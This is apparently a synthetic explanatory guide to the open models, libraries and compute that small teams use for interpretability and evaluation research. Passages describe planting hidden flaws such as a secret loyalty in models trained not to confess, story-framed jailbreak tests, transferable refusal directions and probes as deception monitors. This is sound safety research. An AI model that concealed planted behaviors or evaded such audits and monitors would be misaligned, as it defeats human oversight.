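# Open models and free tools for interpretability and evaluation research by small teams

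## What small teams lacked, and which tools supplied it

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or goals their makers never intended. Much of its experimental work deals with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In 2020, newcomers without the backing of a company or university laboratory could do little of this work. Since about 2022, free models and code have allowed teams of a few people to run experiments in weeks that once needed an engineering staff.

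### Weights, activations and two kinds of question

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The model is a neural network, a very long calculation that runs through a stack of similar stages called layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer with numbers stored in the model, called weights or parameters, and passes on the result. Training sets the weights by going through an enormous amount of text, comparing each prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusting the weights slightly to make that token more likely. The weights don't change after training ends, and anyone who has the file of weights and a large enough computer can run the model.

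Activations are the intermediate results of a model's calculation. They exist only while the model is processing a text, and a different text produces different ones. Researchers care about them because changing them can change the model's output. In *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues gave the words "The truth is the" to Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights. They set three activations in one of its middle layers to 10 and let the calculation continue. This inverted the meaning of the output without changing the weights, so that the model produced, for instance, "lie" instead of "truth".

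Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a model's behavior by the computations inside it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a fairly demanding standard for success: a researcher understands a network when knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal with it. A typical question is how a small model does modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, on which nine plus five makes two. A person adds the numbers and subtracts twelve. The small model that researchers took apart had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which treats numbers as combinations of waves, and they could not have discovered this from its answers alone.

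An evaluation, or eval, is a repeatable test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to build a weapon may comply when the user puts the request in a short story. To check, a tester writes a few hundred such requests, collects the replies and marks each one as a refusal or not. The scorer is the part of the test that marks the replies. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, runs evaluations on a larger scale. Its *Fourth progress report* (2024) mentions tests of publicly available models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards against misuse, and autonomous action.

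Evaluations often need only a model's replies, so a small team can test a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) through its developer's paid interface. Mechanistic interpretability requires the model's activations, so in practice a team needs the weights or the use of a machine that has them.

### The obstacles

Model weights were scarce in 2020. OpenAI had published the weights of GPT-2 the year before, but it offered GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, only through a text-in, text-out interface. In 2024, commercial interfaces still did not provide activations, according to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call lack of access the most fundamental barrier to independent evaluation. Some companies never released their models in any form. Others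 sold access but hid the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible answer, which many standard tests rely on.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, supplied what small teams lacked, but the early ones were weak. GPT-NeoX-20B, released in 2022, scored about 25% when Biderman and colleagues tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Random guessing would score about the same, since each question has four options. Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model released at the end of 2023, scored 67% with the same style of prompt. Researchers who wanted to study how a model works through hard exam questions therefore had to wait for more capable open models.

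Activations were hard to reach even for researchers who had a model's weights. They had to find the right place in the model's code and attach a hook, a piece of code that reads or replaces an activation while the model runs. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, researchers usually wrote new hooks for each experiment. Code for one model often failed on the next because developers lay out and name the parts of their models differently. Large companies had their own tools, such as Garcon, which Anthropic's interpretability team used. When Neel Nanda left that team and tried independent research, he found plenty of free software for using or training models but very little for looking inside them. He became "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling", as he wrote in the documentation of TransformerLens, the library he released in 2022 to fill the gap.

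Nakauchi (2026) writes in *Survey of tools for mechanistic interpretability of transformer language models* that analyzing activations used to require advanced expertise and that maturing tools have gradually lowered the barrier. Nakauchi did not measure this, and Nanda was describing his own product. Still, it is easy to believe that such libraries save labor, since a few lines of code now do what used to take a page of custom hooks.

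Small teams lacked the hardware to run the largest models. By the figures that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite, it takes about a terabyte of memory on graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, just to run a model with 530 billion weights. That much memory requires more than a dozen of the 80-gigabyte processors that well-funded laboratories use. They built the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that keeps large models loaded and runs experiments that researchers submit through a library called nnsight.

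Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also tried to measure how much researchers had been held back. In a sample of 184 interpretability papers, 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, even though much better open-weight models had appeared by then. They suspect that engineering and infrastructure account for part of the gap. Nanda's documentation suggests another explanation, which is that many important problems need only a small model and a free online notebook. Modular addition is one such problem. The 60.6% probably includes both papers by researchers who could not use a bigger model and papers by researchers who did not need one, and the survey gives no way to separate them.

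Sparse autoencoders became a common method for language models only in 2023, and they created an obstacle that small teams had not faced in 2020, because training them is expensive in a way that older techniques are not. These small networks rewrite an activation as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. They help because many of the items match concepts that people can name, which single activations seldom do. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google DeepMind used more than a fifth of the computing power that had gone into training GPT-3 to make a full set for two of its smaller open-weight models and a partial set for a third. It also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, roughly the contents of 20,000 one-terabyte drives. No small team could have paid for this, but Google released the results for free.

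Evaluators had no common way to run a test and record what they had done. The inventors of a test would publish it with some code, and every later team would rewrite that code for its own models, introducing small differences that affected the results. Biderman and colleagues describe a comparison of three implementations of MMLU, which gave widely different scores and ranked the models differently. In their own trials, Mixtral-8x7B scored 57% on a set of school science questions with one common prompt format and 81% with another. Getting such details right can take many hours for a single test, and small teams have the least time to do it.

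They had built their own framework, lm-eval, in response to this problem about three years before they wrote. It lets a researcher run many existing tests on many models with the same settings. On 10 May 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) released Inspect, the library it had built for its own testing, and offered it to start-ups, academics, AI developers and other governments.

| Obstacle | Kind of tool that removed or reduced it | Early example and date |
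|---|---|---|
| No weights for large models | Open-weight models | GPT-NeoX-20B, 2022 |
| New code for every model and experiment | Interpretability libraries | TransformerLens, 2022 |
| Too little computing power for the largest models | Shared remote servers | NDIF, with nnsight, July 2024 (date of the paper) |
| Cost of training sparse autoencoders | Ready-trained autoencoders | Gemma Scope, August 2024 |
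| No shared way to run and record tests | Evaluation frameworks | lm-eval, about 2021; Inspect, May 2024 |

Any claim about how the tools affected the field has to account for their release dates, because a tool cannot have made a type of project popular if that type was already popular before the tool came out. Someone who joined a hackathon in late 2022, for example, could have used TransformerLens on a small model, but Inspect and Gemma Scope were not yet available.

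### Short programs and the hours they allow

Many newcomers first use these tools in a hackathon, a part-time project round or a fellowship. These programs last from a weekend to about three months, and the working time differs greatly between them.

A hackathon usually lasts a weekend. ARENA, a training program for AI safety engineers, held one on interpretability in London on 13 and 14 September 2025, with twelve scheduled hours, from noon to six each day. Each team got $400 of computing credit and optional starter notebooks, so nobody had to begin from an empty file. ARENA's partner, Apart Research, runs hackathons around the world, some of them longer and on other subjects. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-day event in April 2026, online and at several sites, with more than 100 teams expected.

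Participants do not need to know the field. At the Colombian site of another Apart hackathon, according to *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, 33 people came on the first day and 25 of them submitted a report. Most had no earlier experience of AI safety research. Apart Research uses the weekend to select people whose reports show promise, who can then move on to the Studio, a longer program, and later to a fellowship.

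Part-time rounds suit people who are working or studying. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) pairs them remotely with experienced mentors for three months and requires no previous research experience. Its spring 2026 round, which ran from 16 February to 16 May, offered more than 130 projects, which SPAR said typically took 5 to 20 hours a week. That is roughly 65 to 250 hours in total, or from under two weeks to about six weeks of full-time work.

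MATS is a full-time fellowship based in Berkeley and London. Its summer 2026 program had places for 120 fellows with 100 mentors, and MATS says the main phase lasts 10 to 12 weeks. The autumn round ran for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December 2026, and MATS budgeted $8,000 a month for computing, compared with a hackathon team's $400. The winter round will run for twelve weeks between January and April 2027, at 40 hours a week, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, with shorter hours only for exceptional candidates. A fellow therefore has 400 to 480 hours, and some go on to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Fellows apply to streams, each a mentor or group of mentors with a shared research agenda. Some streams work on interpretability or evaluations, while others work on governance or on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical theory of how goal-directed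 systems reason, where a code library is of little help.

### Why weeks matter

Companies now release new frontier models every few months, so a team that spends a year and a half studying one model's behavior may end up describing something few people still use. Evaluations age especially fast. Biderman and colleagues warn that a good testing practice can become obsolete within a year or two. Of the well-known tests on their timeline, researchers ran only two, MMLU and MATH, as the original papers described. The rest came from a time when people used language models differently.

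Interpretability research is less vulnerable to this. The explanation of how a small network does modular addition is as correct today as when researchers found it. Its relevance can change, though, because a mechanism found in a small model may not appear in a large one.

Newcomers have their own reasons to finish a project quickly. SPAR tells applicants that concrete work is a strong signal for future opportunities. MATS fellows who want the extension need a strong project and a mentor's endorsement, and they have roughly ten weeks to earn both. A quick project can also show newcomers that research is the wrong career before they spend much time on it.

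A deadline of ten weeks, or of one weekend, favors questions for which a model, a library and a worked example already exist. Even an important question is a risky choice for someone who must present results in the spring if it needs six months of reading before the first experiment. An assessment of the free tools should therefore cover both how much a small team can do with them and whether they drew newcomers toward mechanistic interpretability and evaluations and away from problems that no library makes easier.

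## Choosing an open-weight model

The choice of model determines which questions a team can ask and how much it will spend on computing. It also affects how much the result will matter to other researchers. Small teams mostly study small models that are at least a year old, while many AI safety concerns are about the largest new ones.

### Interfaces, open weights and fully open models

A developer's API is enough for many evaluations, but it doesn't give access to activations, and the company may change or withdraw the model before anyone repeats the test. With an open-weight model, a team can study the activations or train the model further, and anyone who keeps a copy of the weights can rerun the experiment years later. Licenses vary between models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot as unrestricted and Google's Gemma 4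 31B as restricted in use. Llama, Mistral and Gemma models also require an access token, according to the TransformerLens documentation, so a hackathon team should get one before the event.

To study how a model came to behave as it does, a team usually needs a fully open model, whose developer publishes the training data, the code and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals during training) along with the finished weights. The programmer Willison wrote in 2025 that the Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI stand out among open-weight models because they come with all of these. Pythia, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, is an older fully open family. A team can use the checkpoints to find when a mechanism appears during training, and the data and code to train the model again on altered data. For *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues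 repeated one stage of OLMo 2's training with altered examples. They couldn't have done the same with Llama or Gemma, because Meta and Google have not published the training data for those models.

### What fits on which machine

The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. Developers usually store a parameter in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so a model with 9 billion parameters needs 18 GB for its weights and a model with 70 billion needs 140 GB. Running a model takes some additional memory, so a processor with exactly 18 GB would be too small for the 9-billion-parameter model. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte, cuts the 70-billion-parameter model's weights to 35 GB. The rounding changes the activations slightly, so a finding made at 4 bits is strictly a finding about the rounded model.

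In early December 2026, Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* listed the following rates for graphics processors (GPUs), which the company rents by the second.

| Parameters | Memory at 2 bytes | Memory at 4 bits | A machine that holds the 2-byte version | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 billion | 5.2 GB | 1.3 GB | One RTX A5000 (24 GB) | $0.27 |
| 9 billion | 18 GB | 4.5 GB | One RTX 4090 (24 GB) | $0.89 |
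| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | One A100 (80 GB) | $2.09 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | Two A100s (160 GB) | $4.18 |

Quantized to 4 bits, the 70-billion-parameter model fits on a single 48 GB A40, which rents for $0.59 an hour. Each team at ARENA's London hackathon got $400, enough for about 95 hours on the pair of A100s, far more than the twelve hours scheduled. GPU rental cost is a minor obstacle for most projects on models of this size.

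Prices and supply change, however. Newer processors cost more, from $2.89 to $4.39 an hour for an H100, and Runpod raised its price for the still newer B200 from $7.99 to $8.99 between 21 November and 2 December. In mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), customers were paying well below the median advertised price of $3.53. Early in the year, machines were hard to find at any price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes rental capacity without a contract as sold out across all types of GPU, and puts the rise in the price of one-year H100 contracts at almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. An organizer who expects thirty teams on the same weekend should reserve machines early.

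Saved activations take up disk space as well. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. In Gemma 2 9B the width is 3,584. A team that runs 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens and saves each number in 2 bytes needs

1,000 × 100 × 3,584 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.72 GB per layer,

or about 30 GB for all 42 layers. Runpod charges $0.10 per gigabyte a month for disk space on a running machine, so the whole store costs about $3 a month. Many experiments need far less. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), used only the activation at the last token of each prompt, which would reduce the store to about 7 MB per layer.

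The largest open-weight models are still too expensive for small teams to run themselves. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Even at 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up 1,400 GB, which requires eighteen 80 GB A100s at a total of about $38 an hour. A team can avoid this expense by using a shared service such as NDIF, if the service hosts the model.

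### The usual choices

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and runs on a laptop. The TransformerLens quick-start example loads it on a CPU, and the library's recommended tutorials work through a mechanism that researchers had already found in the model, so beginners can check their answers against the published one. But GPT-2 dates from 2019 and was never trained to act as an assistant, so it is unsuitable for studying refusals or flattery.

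The Pythia models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and aren't assistants. They suit research on how models change during training, because EleutherAI has released checkpoints saved along the way. It has also released several versions that differ only in their random seed, the starting number that fixes details such as the initial weights, so a team that finds something in one version can check whether it was an accident of that training run.

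Research on chat models usually uses the Gemma, Llama or Qwen families. Gemma's advantage is its tooling. *Pando* (Zhong et al., 2026) used the Gemma 2 model with about 2 billion parameters because experiments on it are quick and autoencoders and other interpretability tools for it already existed. Google has since released similar tools for every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (Google DeepMind, *Gemma Scope 2*).

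Researchers can compare their results on Llama with a large body of earlier work, and the 70-billion-parameter versions are big enough to show fairly complicated behavior. Williams (2025), in *The Understanding AI guide to open-weight models*, calls Llama the most prominent open-weight family before January 2025 and Alibaba's Qwen the leading one at the end of that year. Qwen comes in many sizes, which makes it convenient for testing whether a result changes with scale.

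Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer. A team needs one to study whether that written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, and DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss and the Qwen 3 models are all open-weight. Studying them takes more storage. If each of the 1,000 prompts produces 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the saved activations grow from 0.72 GB to 72 GB per layer.

New models now arrive faster than researchers adopt them. Interconnects' *Gemma 4 and what makes an open model succeed* (2026) describes how researchers once moved almost automatically from Llama 2 to Llama 3 and from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, whereas a new release now competes with eight or more others. Published work from 2026 leans toward older models, though the examples here are too few to show how widely each model is used. All eleven models that Armstrong and colleagues tested in November 2026 came out in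 2024 or earlier. The projects for newcomers in EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* that year included work on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Some researchers have moved to newer models, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, hosts autoencoders for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3.

How far open-weight models trail the frontier depends on which models one measures. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, between January and May 2026. The lag was longer in some areas, such as cyberattack skills, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones, which suggests that public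 tests overstate open models' abilities.

These figures are for very large models such as Kimi, which few small teams can run. The models that interpretability researchers study are much further behind. GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship in November 2024, is about as old as the newest models in the study by Armstrong and colleagues. It scores 129 on Epoch AI's index, 30 points below the best model of May 2026. Small teams can choose more capable models than these. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the frontier. Teams often choose an older model for its tools and literature, but they should know how much capability they are giving up.

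### Planting a flaw in order to look for it

Suppose an interpretability method indicates that a model secretly favors one country. With an ordinary model, nobody can check whether this is right, because nobody knows the model's hidden tendencies. Researchers therefore train a flaw into a model and test whether a method, or a person who hasn't been told about the flaw, can find it. They call such a model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

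Training of this kind used to be expensive. Ordinary further training, or fine-tuning, adjusts every weight, and it takes around 16 bytes per parameter to keep track of the adjustments, which comes to more than 1,100 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, LoRA replaces it with

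W + BA,

where B is a tall, thin table and A is a short, wide one. For a table of 3,584 by 3,584, W holds 12.8 million numbers. With a thickness, or rank, of 8, B and A together hold about 57,000, less than half a percent as many. The frozen weights still have to fit in memory, but the bookkeeping for training nearly disappears, and the team can share its flawed model as a small file.

Zhong and colleagues used rank 8 to make 720 flawed models. Each learned a hidden rule for answering a yes-or-no question given ten facts. For example, a model might decide whether to buy a car given facts such as its brand and horsepower. The researchers kept only models that followed their rule in more than 95% of test cases, so it is clear whether a method has recovered the right rule.

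In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted subtler flaws in Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviors, including flattery and a hidden loyalty to Russia's interests, and taught each one in two ways: with sample conversations, or with invented documents describing a model with that behavior. They then trained each resulting model not to confess, using two methods, which gave 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its flaw. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which gave the model many varied text openings to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models and hurt with others, and none did as well overall as the best tools that used only text.

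This ranking would be hard to obtain without known answers, but a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by itself. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the training method that made flaws easiest to find and 22.2% for the one that made them hardest. In a winter fellowship at LASR Labs in London, Szablewski and colleagues made 61 models with one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training until different versions showed the same quirk about equally often, but success at detecting it still varied widely with the training method. When they blended the quirk into OLMo's original training data, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise, it was usually among the hardest to detect. They also trained new models on the outputs of models with a quirk. A method that uses a second language model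 to interpret activations found the quirk in these copies 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% in the models trained directly.

Careless training can also damage the model. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 of the models from *Pando* and found that their chat quality scores had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. They also examined 19 of the models made by Szablewski and colleagues, and found that a simple method for reading activations as words worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). When a method fails on a trained model, the cause may therefore be a weak method or a damaged model.

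They recommend checking that the flaw appears when its trigger is present and not otherwise, and that the model still answers ordinary questions about as well as before. A small team can run these checks. They prefer training on pairs of better and worse answers to training on answers for the model to imitate. If training damages the model, they scale down the update BA, replacing W + BA with W + qBA for some q between 0 and 1. A smaller q restores more of the original model but also removes more of the flaw, and trying several values requires no new training.

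### Whether findings carry over to larger models

The main objection to all this work is that results from a small or old model may not hold for the models that matter. Some behaviors barely exist in small models, and Szablewski and colleagues concede that their models, with about a billion parameters, are probably too small for sophisticated deception. When a behavior exists in models of several sizes, researchers can test whether its mechanism is the same in each.

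Armstrong and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, on eleven chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Earlier work had found that many chat models have a refusal direction, a pattern that makes the model refuse when researchers add it to the activations. The team computed this direction by subtracting a model's average activations on 128 harmless requests from its average on 128 harmful ones. They then ran unlabeled texts through two models and fitted a formula that translates the first model's activations into the second's. They used it to translate the first model's refusal direction, added the result to the second model's activations, and counted how many harmless requests the second model then refused. A score of 100% means the translated direction works as well as the second model's own.

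The average was 54% with a formula fitted only on ordinary questions. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the fitting texts raised it to 102%, while random directions scored 1% or less. Model size made little difference, and a direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 101% in a 70-billion-parameter one. This is good evidence that the models represent refusal in closely related ways, because a translation that preserves only superficial similarities should not control behavior so precisely.

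Translation sometimes failed. A formula fitted only on school mathematics problems scored 2%, because the fitting data did not include the kind of activation it had to translate. With the formula fitted on ordinary questions, a direction for picking correct answers to science questions scored only 16%, with a margin of error that included zero. Armstrong and colleagues left Mistral-7B out of the refusal averages as a target because it refused so few harmful requests to begin with. In Qwen2.5-72B, the refusal direction worked only when they took it from a later layer than in the other models. They also cite a 2026 study by Syed in which directions translated between model families changed behavior no more than random ones did.

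Mechanisms with more parts transfer less consistently between models. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) tracked attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, through the training of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. Heads that attend to the previous token developed similarly in every version, and earlier and more strongly in larger models, but their position in the network was less consistent. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes a similar result for heads that help a model distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word. In versions of Pythia-14M that differed only in their random seed, this ability developed similarly, but the layer with the most important heads varied. A finding about a particular layer may therefore not hold even in another model of the same size trained on the same data.

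Conclusions about training methods can also depend on the model. When Szablewski and colleagues repeated their experiments on Gemma 3 1B, the ranking of training methods by ease of detection stayed largely the same for the Italian food quirk but changed substantially for a set of false beliefs about baking cakes.

None of these experiments used a frontier model. The largest model tested was a 72-billion-parameter model from 2024, run at 4-bit precision. The results give reason to expect simple directions in frontier models, but little reason to expect the details of a mechanism to match. Outsiders can't check either without access to the activations, but they can at least repeat a finding in a second model family and at a larger size. Ten hours with a 70-billion-parameter model on two A100s cost about $42, so a team with a few days left has little reason to report a result from only one small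 model.

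## Reading and changing a model's activations

In most interpretability experiments, researchers load a model, run a prompt, store the activations, form a hypothesis about what some of them do, change those activations, and measure the effect on the output. Free libraries have made these steps quick, but the results are still hard to interpret because small choices in the setup can change which part of the model seems responsible for a behavior.

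### Layers, heads and the residual stream

For each token of a prompt, GPT-2 small keeps a list of 768 numbers. At first the list represents only the token and its position in the text. Each of the model's 12 layers then adds something to it:

list after the layer = list before the layer + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP.

This running sum is called the residual stream. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final token into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token.

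Each layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so a researcher can replace one head's output without changing the others in that layer. The later layers then compute with the altered sum, and any change in the logits comes from that replacement.

### One experiment from start to finish

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The logit difference measures how strongly the model prefers the right name:

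logit difference = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John".

A positive value means that the model assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John". For example, a value of 3.56 means that "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John", because e^3.56 is about 35.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another to test whether it causes a behavior. It needs a second, corrupted prompt whose correct answer is the other name. Here the team changes one word to get "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the right answer. Both prompts must have the same number of tokens, so that every activation in one run has a counterpart in the other. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which uses patching to study how models handle damaged text, excludes pairs of unequal length for this reason.

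The experiment then runs as follows, with illustrative numbers.

1. Load GPT-2 small.
2. Run the clean prompt, save its activations (programmers call this caching) and record the logit difference: 4.0.
3. Run the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference, still as Mary minus John: −2.0.
4. Form a hypothesis, such as that by the start of layer 9 the residual stream at the last token already carries the information about who gave the drink.
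5. Run the corrupted prompt again with a hook that replaces the last token's list at the start of layer 9 with the saved list from the clean run.
6. Record the new logit difference: 2.5.

The patching score puts the result on a common scale:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 − (−2.0)) / (4.0 − (−2.0)) = 4.5 / 6.0 = 0.75.

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, 1 means it fully restored the clean answer, and a negative score means it pushed the model further toward John. Here the patch restored three quarters of the preference for Mary, even though Mary still gave the drink in the prompt.

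Each patch tests one place, so researchers usually repeat the process across the whole model. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* does this with a similar sentence, in which Mary gives John a bottle of milk. The measured logit differences are 4.276 for the clean prompt and −2.738 for the corrupted one. The notebook patches the residual stream at the start of all 12 layers and at every token, which takes about 200 short runs. In the early layers, patching matters only at the name that differs between the prompts. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) then move the information to the last token, where the model uses it to predict a name.

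Some of these scores are known in advance, so the team can use them to check its code for bugs. The tokens before the changed name have identical activations in both runs, so patching them must give exactly 0. Patching the changed name at the start of layer 0 must give exactly 1, since it turns the corrupted prompt back into the clean one.

### What the original study found

The task comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study by Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. They tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences made from 15 templates. The mean logit difference was 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the other one 99.3% of the time. But it gave the right name a mean probability of only 49%, so a stricter definition of success would give a lower figure. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which reuses the task,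 reports an accuracy of about 80%. A team that borrows a task should say exactly what it counts as correct.

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output. They first looked for heads that affected the logits directly, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. For this they invented path patching, which measures a head's effect on one particular later component and excludes effects that pass through other heads. They arrived at a circuit, a set of components that together produce the behavior, with 26 of the model's 144 heads. Its main parts carry out a simple procedure:

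- Duplicate token heads detect that a name has appeared before. In the example, they act at the second "John" and attend to the first.
- S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") pass this information to the last token and steer later heads away from the repeated name.
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

The four S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, where the notebook's patching also shows the information moving. To test whether the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each one would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

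Two other heads lowered the logit of the right name, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. When the researchers disabled all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. So if a team disables a component and sees little change, the model may still normally use that component.

Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit as a whole. They replaced the output of every head outside it with an average from sentences about unrelated names. The circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, but a much smaller circuit did about as well, so this test is fairly easy to pass. In a harder test, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared what remained. The two should have stayed similar if the circuit were complete, but for some sets of heads found by deliberate search, the gap reached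 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. This showed that the circuit was missing something important. They also left the role of the MLPs largely unexplained.

Even so, the explanation led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by picking the name that occurs only once, repeating that name should cause errors. The researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

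The task has since become a standard exercise, so it is useful for learning but unlikely to lead to new discoveries. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main parts of the circuit from memory but wrongly credits Anthropic with the work. If a team asks an AI assistant to analyze this task, the assistant may repeat what it remembers from the literature instead of analyzing it.

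### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect whether some information is present. The most common kind computes

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)),

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a single number. The product w · h multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results. For the residual stream of GPT-2 small, a probe has 768 weights and one extra number to learn, so it trains in seconds on an ordinary laptop once the activations are on disk.

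Suppose a team wants to know whether the model's activations encode which name the sentence repeats. It collects the activations at the last token for a few hundred sentences, labels each one "first name repeated" or "second name repeated", and trains a probe on most of them. If the probe does well on the rest, the information can be recovered from a weighted sum of the activations. The team can repeat the test on every layer to see where the information becomes available.

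A probe alone can't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. In GPT-2 small, for example, each MLP expands a token's 768 numbers to 3,072, then multiplies them by a table of weights that brings them back to 768. That table must ignore at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 independent directions, or patterns of change, in the larger list. Changes along these directions never reach the output, but a probe trained on the 3,072 numbers can read them all. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call such directions causally disconnected. To show that the model uses what a probe has found, the team has to change the activation along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes as predicted.

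Probes are still useful when the team only needs detection. A monitor can flag deceptive answers by detecting a side effect of deception, as long as that side effect also appears wherever the monitor is used.

### TransformerLens, nnsight and plain hooks

PyTorch, the software used to build most language models, has its own hooks, which work on any PyTorch model without another library but take a little more code. In the experiment that turned "truth" into "lie" in Llama 3.1 8B, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues needed six lines for the intervention in plain PyTorch and three with nnsight. A PyTorch hook also stays attached until the code removes it, so a forgotten one can spoil every later run. TransformerLens normally removes temporary hooks automatically, but they can remain if an error interrupts the run. Rerunning the clean prompt at the end and comparing its logits with those from the first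 clean run can reveal a leftover hook.

TransformerLens, Nanda's library, gives the parts of every model the same names, so code written for GPT-2 needs few changes to work on Llama. Earlier versions did this by rebuilding each model inside the library. The library's maintainer, Larson (2026), writes in *TransformerLens 3.0* that adding new models was the biggest problem with those versions, because each new design took considerable work and any difference from the original could be a bug. Version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, introduced TransformerBridge, which keeps the original code from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, and adds the common names to it.

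According to the documentation, the library now supports more than 9,000 models in over 50 families. The number is large because one adapter covers every model with the same design, and the maintainers have not checked each model. They publish a table of the models they have verified end to end, which a team should check before committing to one. At release, the bridge also lacked the old setting for splitting a model across several GPUs, which a 70-billion-parameter model needs at full size. Larson planned to add a replacement within about three months. The depscope package listing *transformer-lens* shows a later version, 3.1.0.

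A researcher using nnsight opens a block of code around a model run and writes the changes in the order they should happen. nnsight works with any PyTorch model, and one extra setting sends the same experiment to NDIF, a remote service that requires a key. It helps to check which models NDIF currently hosts before planning a project around one. Version 0.8.4 of nnsight dates from November 2026.

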